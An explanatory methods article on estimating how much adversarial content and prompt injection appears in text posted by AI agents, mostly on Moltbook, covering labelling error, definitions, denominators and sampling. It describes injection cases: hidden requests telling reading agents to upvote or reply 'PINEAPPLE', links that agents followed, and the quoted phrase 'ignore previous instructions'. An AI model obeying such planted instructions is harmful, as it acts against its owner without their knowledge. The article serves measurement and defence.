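# How to measure the prevalence of adversarial content in text written by AI agents

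## What prevalence is and how labelling errors distort it

AI agents are programs built on language models. Besides answering questions, they browse the web, run code, send messages and post online. Some of the text they produce is adversarial, meaning that it serves to manipulate, defraud or attack whoever reads it. Prompt injection, a form particular to this setting, is text written so that an AI system reading it treats it as an instruction. An agent with access to its owner's files may carry that instruction out. The prevalence of adversarial content is the share of a defined body of text that truly belongs to a defined adversarial category. To measure it, researchers choose the body of text and the category, have a person or a program label the text, and then work out how far the labels can be trusted.

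Counting complaints can't replace measuring prevalence, because users under-report many harms and rare categories draw too few reports to track. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives these reasons in describing how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates prevalence every day.

### The text that agents write

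Coding agents write issues and pull requests on GitHub, a code-hosting site. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, with a description and often a discussion. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 pull requests from five agents. Agents that work in teams also write to one another, and *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) gathered 41,330 traces of these exchanges from five multi-agent systems. Research agents write papers. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a research corpus that agents produced with no scientific input from the people who released it.

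The remaining kind of text is posts and comments on social networks for agents, which researchers have searched for attacks most often. Nearly all of that work concerns Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit, except that the accounts that post, comment and vote in its topical forums, called submolts, belong to AI agents. The site grew up around OpenClaw, agent software that runs on a user's own machine and can manage its files. Users create an OpenClaw agent and then direct it to join (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). Meta bought the site in March 2026. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,251,763 posts and 17,746,686 comments from 183,565 accounts by the end of July. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports more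 than 4 million posts and 19 million comments in a revision dated October.

"Agent-written" is a loose description of this text. People write the configuration files that set an agent's persona and posting rules, and *When Agents Talk*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), points out that a person can also post through an agent's account using the site's programming interface (API). Researchers can see the account and the text, but they usually can't see which model wrote a post, what prompt it was given, or whether a model wrote it at all.

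Many of them work from a public copy, the Moltbook Observatory Archive. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, document a release with 2,615,098 posts and 1,213,007 comments from 27 January to 14 April 2026. Their collector requests the newest 50 posts from the API every two minutes, so it can collect at most 36,000 a day. That was ample in March and April, when the median day had about 20,000 posts. But on 9 February there were 371,085 posts, and they estimate that the collector caught fewer than a tenth of them.

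The Archive's coverage of comments is much less complete than its coverage of posts. Only 23.8% of the posts that reported having comments have at least one in the release. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) used a later edition, which runs to 6 May and contains 3,105,136 posts and 1,691,560 comments. The collection by Di Ciocco and colleagues ran twelve weeks longer and holds about 5% more posts but ten times as many comments. A share computed from the Archive is therefore much better evidence about Moltbook's posts than about its comments.

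### Four counts and five rates

These bodies of text are too large for anyone to read in full, so a labeller marks which posts are adversarial. The labeller can be a keyword list, a trained classifier, a language model or, for small samples, a person. Every labeller misses some adversarial posts and wrongly marks some harmless ones.

In an invented example, 2,000 of 200,000 posts are adversarial, meaning that a careful human reader applying the written definition would call them adversarial. That reader's verdict is the reference label. The labeller correctly marks 80% of the adversarial posts and wrongly marks 5% of the others as adversarial.

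| | Truly adversarial | Truly not adversarial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller marks positive | 1,600 | 9,900 | 11,500 |
| Labeller marks negative | 400 | 188,100 | 188,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

The prevalence, written θ, is the first column's total divided by the grand total (2,000 / 200,000 = 1%). The raw share is the uncorrected share of posts that the labeller marks positive (11,500 / 200,000 = 5.75%). Epidemiologists, who face the same problem with imperfect medical tests, call the raw share the apparent prevalence.

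The labeller's recall, r, also called sensitivity, is the share of truly adversarial posts that it marks, here 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.80. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of truly harmless posts that it marks, here 9,900 / 198,000 = 0.05. Specificity is 1 − f. Precision is the share of marked posts that are truly adversarial, here 1,600 / 11,500, or 13.9%.

This labeller therefore overstates the prevalence almost sixfold, and about six in seven of the posts it marks are harmless, even though its recall and false positive rate sound respectable. Its accuracy, the share of all posts that it labels correctly, is 94.9%, which is lower than the 99% that a labeller would score by marking nothing.

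Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single column of the table. Precision is calculated from both columns, so it depends on how common adversarial posts are. If a fifth of the posts were adversarial, the same labeller, with r and f unchanged, would have a precision of 80%. A precision measured on one body of text therefore can't be carried over to another, especially if the first was enriched with attacks.

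### From prevalence to raw share

The raw share has two sources. Adversarial posts make up a fraction θ of the text, and the labeller marks a fraction r of them. Harmless posts make up the remaining 1 − θ, and it marks a fraction f of those. Hence

raw share = r·θ + f·(1 − θ).

With the example's numbers, this is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.008 + 0.0495 = 0.0575. Only the first term, 0.8 percentage points, comes from adversarial posts. Dobi and colleagues use the same equation at Pinterest, where they count views of content rather than items. The equation still holds if r and f are also weighted by views.

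Collecting the terms in θ gives raw share = f + (r − f)·θ, a straight line that equals f when θ = 0. The example's labeller would therefore flag 5% of posts even if none were adversarial. The raw shares it would produce at other prevalences are as follows.

| True prevalence | Raw share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.08% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 13.9% |
| 5% | 8.75% | 45.7% |
| 20% | 20.00% | 80.0% |
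| 40% | 35.00% | 91.4% |

Prevalence rises tenfold between the first row and the second, but the raw share rises by only about two-thirds of a percentage point. The raw share would rise by about as much if rewording a prompt pushed the false positive rate from 5% to 5.7%. At the low end of the range, then, the raw share from this labeller mostly reflects its false positive rate.

### The break-even point

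False positives add f·(1 − θ) to the raw share and missed posts subtract (1 − r)·θ from it. The raw share is correct when these amounts are equal, and solving f·(1 − θ) = (1 − r)·θ for θ gives the break-even prevalence

θ* = f / (f + 1 − r).

For the example this is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. If 40,000 of the 200,000 posts were adversarial, the labeller would miss 8,000 of them and wrongly mark 8,000 others. Its total of 40,000 would be correct, but a fifth of the posts it marked would not be adversarial. Its raw share is too high when the true prevalence is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%.

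The prevalence is of course the unknown, which might seem to make the break-even point useless in practice. It doesn't. Subtracting θ* from both sides of the identity leaves

raw share − θ* = (r − f)·(θ − θ*).

A useful labeller marks a larger share of adversarial posts than of harmless ones, so r − f is positive, and the raw share and the prevalence must lie on the same side of θ*. A researcher who knows r and f can therefore tell from the raw share whether it is too high or too low. A raw share of 5.75% is below the θ* of 20%, so the prevalence is lower than 5.75%. Calculating how much lower requires inverting the identity with good estimates of r and f.

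Labelling errors usually cause rare categories to be overstated because harmless posts far outnumber adversarial ones. In the example there are 99 harmless posts for every adversarial one, so wrongly marking 5% of the harmless posts produces nearly five false detections per adversarial post. Missed posts can't offset these, since the labeller cannot miss more adversarial posts than exist. Dobi and colleagues express the relative error as f/θ − (1 − r + f). The first term grows without limit as the category gets rarer, while the second stays below one for any labeller with r above f. In their illustration, the prevalence and the false positive rate are both 0.1%, an error rate most people would call excellent. About half of the marked items are still false detections, and with a recall of 0.90 the raw share is 90% too high.

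Improving recall does little about this. Perfect recall would move the example's raw share from 5.75% to 5.95%, further from the truth. Halving recall to 0.40 would lower the raw share only to 5.35%, while halving the false positive rate would lower it to 3.28%. Better recall also raises the break-even point. At r = 0.95, with f unchanged, it is 50%, so the labeller overstates every category that makes up less than half of the text. A team that wants to find and remove attacks still needs high recall, but the false positive rate matters far more for estimating a rare share, so Pinterest's team tunes its labelling prompts to keep false positives down, subject to a minimum recall.

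### Labellers that understate

"Rare" here means below a particular labeller's break-even point, which can be very low. Suppose we label the same 200,000 posts by searching for a short list of telltale phrases. The search wrongly marks only 0.1% of the harmless posts but catches only 30% of the attacks, because most attackers use other wording. It marks 798 posts, of which 600 are adversarial and 198 are harmless. About three-quarters of its hits are correct, but its raw share is 0.40%, well under half of the true 1%. The raw share is too low because the true prevalence is far above the search's break-even point, which is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.70), or about 0.14%.

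Misses can make a count far too low, as one study of coding agents shows, though it counted an agent's commits (saved changes to code) rather than attacks. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched a large collection of public repositories for commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They found 28,154 by looking up the agent's own account address, the signal most adoption studies rely on. When they also searched for the signatures the agent leaves in commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, so the address lookup alone had found 3.3% of the combined total. An address lookup should produce few false positives, and with f near zero, almost nothing offsets the misses. The true recall may be even lower than 3.3%, because the combined total is a lower bound.

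On the same posts, with the same true prevalence, the invented labeller with f = 0.05 gives an estimate of 5.75% and the phrase list gives 0.40%, a fourteenfold difference.

A labeller's r and f are averages over a particular body of text, so they change with the text. Gautam and colleagues found that 64.1% of Moltbook posts matched their patterns for cryptocurrency, so a classifier that tends to mistake coin promotion for manipulation would have a much higher false positive rate there than on discussions of pull requests. Both r and f also change with the definition. When Pinterest's specialists review the labeller's false positives, they find mostly material that the written policy only just permits. If the policy prohibited slightly more, many of those errors would become correct detections, and the prevalence would rise.

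Published figures for Moltbook range from 0.35% to 18.28% of posts. Gautam and colleagues produced the lower figure by matching posts to patterns of prompt injection, and 10a Labs produced the higher one by classing posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. This fiftyfold difference combines the effects of labelling error, different categories and different selections of posts.

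## Choosing the category, the unit and the denominator

Researchers studying Moltbook have counted five different things under names such as "attack", "risk" and "harmful content": a topic, a particular wording, a rhetorical tactic, an instruction aimed at a machine reader, and a harmful act.

### Five meanings of "adversarial"

Counting every post that touches on a topic gives the broadest measure. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that 28.7% of 137,485 posts touched on safety-related themes. These posts include warnings to agents about hackers, but also posts about whether agents are conscious. Consciousness and agency is the second largest of the six themes, at 12.88% of posts, behind security and attacks at 13.63%. The six shares add up to 55.7%, well above 28.7%, because many posts fall under more than one theme.

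A category based on wording is easier to define. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) counted posts with action-inducing language, such as "run", "use", "must" or "how to", and found it in 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%). They do not try to infer harmful intent, so "Use a strong password" would count, as would "run this command to send me your keys".

Rhetorical tactics are ways of putting pressure on a reader. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes a post as manipulative if it uses love-bombing, appeals to fear, demands for obedience or anti-human rhetoric. It has separate classes for toxic posts (harassment and hate speech) and malicious ones (such as scams and privacy leaks). 10a Labs used nearly the same three classes in *When Agents Talk* and found a similar total, with 18.28% of posts in the three classes compared with 18.58% for Jiang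 and colleagues. The malicious shares were also close, at 1.48% and 1.43%, but 10a Labs found 3.7% toxic and 12.88% manipulative, while Jiang and colleagues found 10.44% and 6.71%. The 10a Labs data run almost two weeks longer, which may explain part of the difference, but the teams may also have distinguished hostility from manipulation differently. 10a Labs warns that its manipulative class may be too broad. Jiang and colleagues also put 8.41% of posts in a separate "edgy" class, meaning irony or mild provocation without harm. Counting those as harmful would raise their total to 27%.

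An instruction aimed at a machine reader is prompt injection. *Risk Assessment Report* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) found it in 506 of 19,802 posts (2.6%) from the site's first four days. The most prolific account hid a request inside tags, asking any AI agent reading the post to upvote it and follow another account. A human reader would hardly call this polite request manipulative, so a count of rhetorical tactics could easily miss it. It is still adversarial because it addresses software that may comply without its owner knowing.

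Text alone can't establish that an agent carried out a harmful act. A contributor to *moltbook data repository*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, thinks that language models made up many of the stories on Moltbook, possibly a big majority. A post in which an agent describes deleting its owner's files is therefore weak evidence that it deleted any. Zenity Labs, a security research group, counted acts directly by publishing posts designed to make agents follow a harmless link, then logging visits to the linked page. Over 1,000 separate agent endpoints visited within a week, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook the thriving social network for AI agents*. This method doesn't require labelling text, but converting the count to a rate requires knowing how many agents read the posts.

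Four of the best-known Moltbook figures use four of these definitions.

| Source | Share of posts | What counts | Posts examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 28.7% | Safety-related themes | 137,485 |
| Manik and Wang | 18.4% | Action-inducing language | 39,026 |
| *When Agents Talk* | 18.28% | Toxic, manipulative or malicious content | 228,684 |
| Riegler and Gautam | 2.6% | Prompt injection | 19,802 |

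The rates of 18.4% and 18.28% measure largely different things, so their similarity is not a replication. For example, the 18.4% includes a friendly installation guide but not a plain insult, and the 18.28% does the opposite.

These studies also cover different periods and use different labellers, so the table can't isolate the effect of the definition. Two figures from Zhang and colleagues come closer because they draw on the same nine days of data. In that archive, 28.7% of posts touched on safety. The team also searched for specific kinds of attack and found 15,915 instances, of which 3.7% were prompt injection. That is about 590 instances in 483,065 posts and comments, or 0.12%.

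### Using an attack and mentioning one

Philosophers distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it. A post that tells its readers to "ignore previous instructions" uses an attack phrase. A post that warns, "Beware of anyone who writes 'ignore previous instructions'", only mentions the phrase, so it isn't an attack even though it contains the same words. Mentions are likely to be common on Moltbook because security is a popular subject there. *When Agents Talk* maps the site's most-discussed posts by topic, and supply-chain security and trust in code form the third largest topic.

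*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) found injection-related content in 1.5% of 370,737 posts. The study tracked how references to injection spread, so its figure can include warnings about injection as well as attempts.

Some posts are hard to classify even for a careful reader. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples of prompt injection is a post that describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes working code to exploit it. The post is a bug report, and the attack it describes targets the website rather than the agents reading it. But an agent could run the code, so calling the post a mere mention of an attack understates the danger. They also describe a post titled "AI Agent Security Research" with a hidden instruction to reply "PINEAPPLE" and a username. This is a real use of prompt injection, since it works only on agents that obey text they were only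 supposed to read, but all it does is reveal which agents those are. A definition has to state whether published exploit code and harmless tests count, so that annotators don't each decide for themselves.

Defining the category by the writer's intent doesn't settle such cases, because the reader can't see intent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes prompt injection as content "crafted so a model treats it as instructions", and "crafted" refers to the writer's purpose. An attacker could have published exactly the same text as Zenity Labs did, but with a harmful page behind the link. 10a Labs defines its malicious class by "explicit malicious intent", but cautions in *When Agents Talk* that its labels are assessments of risk and not of verified intent.

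A workable definition therefore relies on features that two people can check in the text. It might cover any post that instructs AI readers to do something other than discuss the post, unless the instruction is quoted as an example. The PINEAPPLE test and Zenity's links would count, but so would a legitimate installation guide, which researchers probably wouldn't want to include. A further condition can exclude most guides, for instance that the instruction must be hidden from human readers or be a request for a password or key. Any such condition will also exclude some real attacks, and a study should state which ones.

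### What to count: posts, accounts, templates, conversations or views

The unit can change a rate as much as the definition does. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 1.5% of posts were injection-related. These posts came from 3.4% of accounts (1,586 of 46,872) and appeared in 6.8% of communities (288 of 4,257). An account or community counts if it has at least one such post, so larger units tend to have higher rates.

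The order reverses when a few accounts post very heavily. 10a Labs traced 7,179 hostile, manipulative or deceptive posts from a single day to two accounts, probably run by the same operator. These posts make up 3.1% of the posts in *When Agents Talk* but came from about 0.005% of its accounts. If the classifier flagged all of them, leaving them out would lower the study's headline rate from 18.28% to 15.6%.

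Those two accounts mostly repeated themselves, which is a reason to count distinct templates, treating identical or nearly identical texts as one. Zhang and colleagues found one piece of code for minting a cryptocurrency token posted 2,411 times under 136 names. Those posts make up 1.8% of the posts in their data and come from 0.5% of the accounts, but they count as one template. Someone designing a filter needs the number of templates to know how many different attacks there are, while a moderator who has to remove the posts needs the number of posts. Counting templates also requires a rule for near-copies, such as a variant in one of the floods 10a Labs logged that differed by a lobster emoji.

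A conversation is the natural unit when an agent reads the whole thread before replying, because one adversarial comment can be enough to affect the reply. If 2% of comments are adversarial and they are distributed at random, the probability that a thread of 20 comments contains at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Real attacks cluster, which would lower the share of affected threads, but usually not to anywhere near 2%.

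None of these units reflects how often anyone reads the text. For that, each post has to count in proportion to its views. If post i has vᵢ views, and yᵢ is 1 when the post is adversarial and 0 otherwise, then

exposure-weighted prevalence = Σ vᵢyᵢ / Σ vᵢ.

The numerator is the number of views of adversarial posts, and the denominator is the number of views of all posts. Their ratio equals the ordinary prevalence multiplied by the average views per adversarial post and divided by the average views per post. Two invented forums with 1,000 posts each show how far this ratio can differ from the ordinary prevalence.

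| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial posts | 100, with 2 views each | 10, with 2,000 views each |
| Harmless posts | 900, with 50 views each | 990, with 20 views each |
| Share of posts | 10% | 1% |
| Share of views | 0.4% | 50.3% |

Measured by posts, adversarial content is ten times as prevalent in Forum A as in Forum B. But an agent browsing Forum A will rarely meet an attack, while half the posts it reads in Forum B are attacks. This happens when the attacks in Forum A are spam that nobody opens and the few attacks in Forum B reach the top of the feed.

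It is hard to know which forum Moltbook resembles because the Observatory Archive, as Manik and Wang describe it, records each post's score and number of comments but not its views. Scores and comments are imperfect substitutes for views. Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts had a mean score of 309.3 and a mean of 8.0 comments, compared with 51.3 and 3.8 for other posts. If 4% of posts were attacks, their share would be 20% when weighted by score and 8% when weighted by comments. Scores are the worse substitute because a few posts with scores above 500,000 can dominate a mean, and because the injections that Riegler and Gautam found ask readers for upvotes, so a successful attack raises its own score.

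### Checking the denominator

Sometimes a published rate doesn't match the counts printed beside it. Riegler and Gautam describe their 506 posts as 2.6% "of all content", but 2.6% is the share of posts. Adding the 2,812 comments in their data to the denominator would lower the figure to 2.2%. Those comments were only about 1% of the 232,813 that Moltbook reported at the time, so the data can't support a rate for content as a whole. Simula, the researchers' own institute, repeats the looser wording in *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, describing the finding as more than two percent of the content.

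*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) contains a larger discrepancy. Keane collected 15,200 posts and 32,535 comments from Moltbook, 47,735 items in all, and later expanded the collection to 137,014 items. The printed results are as follows.

| Collection | Injections | Items | Printed rate | Injections / items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 4,209 | 47,735 | 18.85% | 8.82% |
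| Extended | 13,799 | 137,014 | 10.07% | 10.07% |

The extended rate is correct, but the initial rate of 18.85% is more than twice the 8.8% that the paper's own counts give (4,209 injections in 47,735 posts and comments). A rate of 18.85% would require a denominator of about 22,300, and no such number appears in the paper. Dividing by posts alone gives 27.7%, and dividing by comments alone gives 12.9%. The numerator is unlikely to be the mistake, because Keane gives 4,209 repeatedly, and 18.85% of 47,735 would be about 9,000 injections.

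Keane reports that the injection rate fell from 18.85% in the initial collection to 10.07% in the extended one, and attributes the fall entirely to sampling bias. A single account, moltshellbroker, produced 27% of the injections in the initial collection (1,137 of 4,209) but only 3.1% in the extended one. By the paper's printed counts, however, the rate rose from 8.8% to 10.1%.

The explanation would be insufficient even if 18.85% were right. Removing the account's 1,137 injections from both the 4,209 injections and the implied 22,300 items leaves a rate of about 14.5%, still far above 10.07%. The account's injection count also drops from 1,137 in the initial collection to about 428 (3.1% of 13,799) in the extended one. An extended collection should contain everything in the original, so either this one left out earlier items, the detection changed, or one of the figures is wrong. Sampling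 windows can distort a rate on a site where posting is so concentrated, but Keane's figures don't show that they did here.

Keane's definition of injection includes embedded marketing, with 704 cases in the initial collection, although an advertisement need not instruct a machine to do anything. The detection was also unreliable. *The Substring Trap*, a later page that Keane hosts, reports that fixing a keyword fault cut the rate in a corpus of 207,391 items from 9.87% to 1.48%. The 10.07% figure is therefore probably far too high, even though it was calculated correctly.

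### How much of the text agents wrote alone

A denominator of "agent-written posts" assumes that agents wrote them. Manik and Wang state that the Archive contains no human-generated content, although people can post through agents' accounts. A breach of Moltbook's database showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. A researcher at the security company Tenable posed as an agent on the site for *Undercover on Moltbook* and found it difficult to tell real bots, fake bots and disguised humans apart. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaks during North American and European business hours, which suggests that many owners prompt their agents by hand, but the same peaks would appear if owners switched their computers off at night.

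Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human influence from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents have a "heartbeat" that wakes them at set intervals, at least four hours apart on Moltbook, to read the site and perhaps post. An agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, while a person who prompts it at irregular times will make its posting less regular. Li measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give about 0.1. Intervals of 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 30 hours and 90 minutes give more than 1.5. Li treats accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

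This measure needs at least five posts per account, and only 9,838 of 55,932 accounts had that many. Of those, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li therefore classified 2.7% of all accounts as autonomous and 9.6% as human-influenced, and more than four-fifths remain unclassified. The autonomous accounts posted about twice as often as the human-influenced ones, so their share of posts among classifiable accounts is probably higher than 15.3%.

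Irregular timing can have causes other than human prompting. An agent that posts every four hours by day but runs on a laptop that sleeps for twelve hours at night has intervals of 4, 4, 4 and 12 hours. Its coefficient of variation is about 0.6, which is in the ambiguous middle range even though no human prompted it. A script that posts a thousand times in a minute and then pauses for hours scores as human-influenced. That score is right in that a person is responsible for the posts, but it doesn't show that a person wrote each one. A person can also schedule dictated posts at regular intervals so that they score as autonomous.

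Li had no accounts whose true status was known, and relied mainly on a shutdown of about 44 hours to validate the method. After the shutdown, owners had to log their agents in again. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first. Elsewhere, Li reports that the autonomous share peaked at 47.9% over the first few days after the restart, and explains this by saying that heartbeat-driven agents returned before their human operators did. The two figures cover different periods and could both be correct, but the explanations contradict each other. If either order of return would have counted as confirmation, the shutdown doesn't test the method very well.

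Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that no method can determine whether an agent wrote a particular post on its own or on its owner's instruction. For any post that an agent wrote on its own, an owner could have written a private instruction, specifying the topic, style and approximate time, that led to exactly the same post, with the same text, timing, community, votes and replies. Since outsiders never see the instruction, both histories fit everything they can observe. Their argument has one partial exception. If an agent reacts to a sudden event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it probably acted alone, though a slow reaction is not evidence either way. A site that disclosed its agents' instructions would remove much of the problem.

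The argument rules out certainty about individual posts, but regular timing is still some evidence of autonomy if few owners bother to imitate a heartbeat. Turning that evidence into a percentage would require a set of accounts whose owners had disclosed how they ran them, and no one has published such a set for Moltbook.

Whether it matters if a person or a model wrote a post depends on the question. 10a Labs argues in *When Agents Talk* that its findings don't depend on authorship, because an agent that obeys a hidden command is equally compromised whoever wrote it. A study of risk to readers should cover everything posted from agents' accounts. To measure how often agents turn to manipulation of their own accord, researchers would have to count only the posts that no person dictated, a much smaller population that nobody can yet identify. Michael Riegler, who helped to find the 506 injections,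 told Simula that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave as they did.

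## Drawing a sample from text that comes in bursts and copies

Most published rates for Moltbook depend on which posts a program managed to download from the site and which of those a team then chose to label. Survey statisticians call the list they sample from the sampling frame. Here the frame is the crawl, the set of downloaded posts.

A language model can now label every post in a crawl, so researchers can skip the second selection. Jiang and colleagues labelled 44,376 posts this way, and 10a Labs labelled 228,684 for *When Agents Talk*. A complete count describes the crawl without sampling error, but it provides no information about the posts that the crawl missed.

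### What a crawl leaves out

Suppose a crawl contains a fraction c of all posts, with prevalence θ₁ among the collected posts and θ₂ among the missing ones. For the site as a whole,

prevalence = c·θ₁ + (1 − c)·θ₂.

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) collected 2.19 million posts up to 29 March, about 92.8% of the number Moltbook reported. If 1% of the posts in a crawl with this coverage were adversarial, the prevalence on the whole site would be 0.93% if none of the missing posts were adversarial and 8.1% if all of them were. The textbook margin of error for 2.19 million posts is only about ±0.01 percentage points, because it accounts for chance in the selection but not for missing posts.

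The upper extreme is implausible, but adversarial posts are more likely than others to go missing because moderators delete them. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), a collection from the site's first 12 days, lacks deleted, private and heavily moderated content, so it over-represents content that survived the site's filters. A crawler that visits within minutes of posting will catch more of the content that is later removed than one that visits weeks later, so two teams can find different rates for the same day.

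A crawl can also contain posts that agents never saw. On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before a new post became publicly visible. Over the following week, 66.8% of the posts that Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected for *Form Without Function* had the status "pending". If those posts stayed hidden, they belong in a study of what agents tried to publish but not in a study of what agents could read.

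Sometimes the site's technical limits determine the sample. Ting et al. (2026) planned to collect 10,000 posts for *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, but limits on API requests left them with 3,050. Comments are even harder to collect because the API returns at most 100 per request. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that the 0.49% of posts with at least 100 comments contain roughly 62% of all comments. Their crawler makes repeated requests to retrieve the longer threads. A crawler that stopped at 100 comments per post would miss about half of the site's comments, all from its busiest threads.

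Comparing a crawl with another team's is an easy way to check its coverage. The posts in *When Agents Talk* date from 28 January to 13 February. Ayan counted 371,221 posts on 9 February alone and about 1.1 million by 12 February, so the 10a Labs crawl holds at most about a fifth of the posts from its period. The harmful share it found, 18.28%, covers only the posts it collected. On 9 February, 96% of posts were token transactions, mostly short machine-readable messages that claim units of a cryptocurrency, so many of the missing posts were probably harmless. If all the missing posts were harmless, the harmful share for the whole site would have been below 4%.

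The same kind of comparison suggests that the Observatory Archive is more complete than its creators believe. Gautam and colleagues estimate that they missed more than nine-tenths of the posts from 9 February, but their count for that day almost equals Ayan's. Moltbook reported 2,364,747 posts by 29 March, and at the usual rate of about 20,000 a day it would have had about 2.69 million by 14 April. The Archive has 2,615,098 posts, which is 97% of that total. The gap they estimate would alone be 12% of the total, so the Archive probably contains most of the posts from 9 February, perhaps because the collector went back for them later.

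The dates of a crawl also affect the rate. Jiang and colleagues stopped collecting posts at the end of January, and 84% of the posts they collected come from the final day. Later crawls span several changes to the site's rules. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the weeks before and after 25 February, when the site also relaxed its guidance on following other agents. Daily posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Around 1 March the site told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and daily volume fell by about half. An average over such a period depends heavily on the start and end dates, so a study should also give the rate for each day or week.

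### How one flood changes a rate

On 31 January, an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute, according to *When Agents Talk*. The posts repeated a slogan that ended "No more humans". Posts from that minute made up 2.2% of all posts in a seventeen-day crawl.

Jiang and colleagues found the same flood in their smaller crawl. They converted each post to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped posts with very similar embeddings. The largest group contained 4,535 posts, all from Hackerclaw. Most of the flood fell in the hour from 16:00, when agents published about 7,490 posts and the labeller marked 4,995 of them (66.71%) as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Leaving out this hour lowers the study's share of harmful posts from 18.6% to 8.8%.

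The effect of a flood is easy to calculate. Suppose a flood makes up a fraction q of all posts, the labeller marks every copy as harmful, and the harmful share of the other posts is h. The overall share is then q + (1 − q)·h, so the flood has added

q·(1 − h).

For the Hackerclaw cluster, q is 10.2%. If the labeller marked every copy, then h is 9.3% and the flood added 9.3 percentage points, which is half of the published rate. In the running example of 200,000 posts, a flood of 5,000 adversarial copies would raise the prevalence from 1% to 3.4%.

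These figures weaken the apparent agreement between Jiang and colleagues (18.58% harmful) and 10a Labs (18.28%). Hackerclaw's flood makes up a much larger share of Jiang and colleagues' crawl than of 10a Labs'. Without the floods, the rates are about 9.3% and 15.6%.

The flood also affects the balance between classes. Of the 4,634 posts that Jiang and colleagues' labeller marked as toxic, 3,987 (86%) came from the peak hour. Most of the toxic class therefore seems to depend on how the labeller classified a single slogan that was repeated thousands of times. If the labeller had marked the slogan as manipulative instead, manipulation would have been by far the larger class, as it is in the 10a Labs data.

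Prolific accounts can have a similar effect over a longer period. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten of 30,528 authors produced 20.5% of the items labelled harmful. But the harmful shares the study reports for each author imply that these ten also wrote about 276,000 posts and comments, or 11% of everything labelled, so leaving them out lowers the overall harmful share by only about three percentage points. The labels cover a "filtered dataset" of 394,221 of the 1,312,238 posts, and the paper does not define the filter, so it is unclear what population the overall harmful share describes.

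| Study | Published harmful share | What is left out | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 18.6% | Hackerclaw's 4,535 near-copies | 9.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 18.6% | The peak hour | 8.8% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 18.3% | Two campaigns, 7,179 posts | 15.6% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27.6% | Ten authors | 24.7% |

The first and third rows assume that the labeller marked every post in the flood as harmful.

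Harmless copies lower the measured prevalence instead. Ayan classed 62.8% of posts as transactional, nearly all of them templated messages for claiming tokens. If none of these are adversarial, prevalence is 2.7 times as high among the remaining posts as among all posts. If the Archive has the same share of transactional posts, the 0.35% of its posts that matched prompt injection patterns would be about 0.95% of its non-transactional posts.

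The rate after removing duplicates also depends on how duplicates are defined. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 34.1% of messages in the first three and a half days were exact copies of viral templates. Gautam and colleagues counted posts as duplicates if they shared both an author and a title, and found that 14.3% of posts were duplicates. Their rule misses copies posted under different author names, and it wrongly counts different texts as duplicates when one agent posts them under the same title, such as "Daily update". They give the rule's precision as 100% by definition, which is true only if a duplicate means a title repeated by the same author.

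A study should therefore report the rate both with and without copies, along with the rule for identifying them. The rule has to apply to harmless posts as well as adversarial ones. If a team counts all the copies of an attack as one post but leaves a million copied token messages in the denominator, attacks will look much rarer than they would with all copies included or all copies removed.

### How much a clustered sample is worth

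Posts from one account tend to resemble one another, so labelling ten of them provides less information than labelling one post from each of ten accounts. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If a sample contains m posts from each account, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two posts from the same account, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ.

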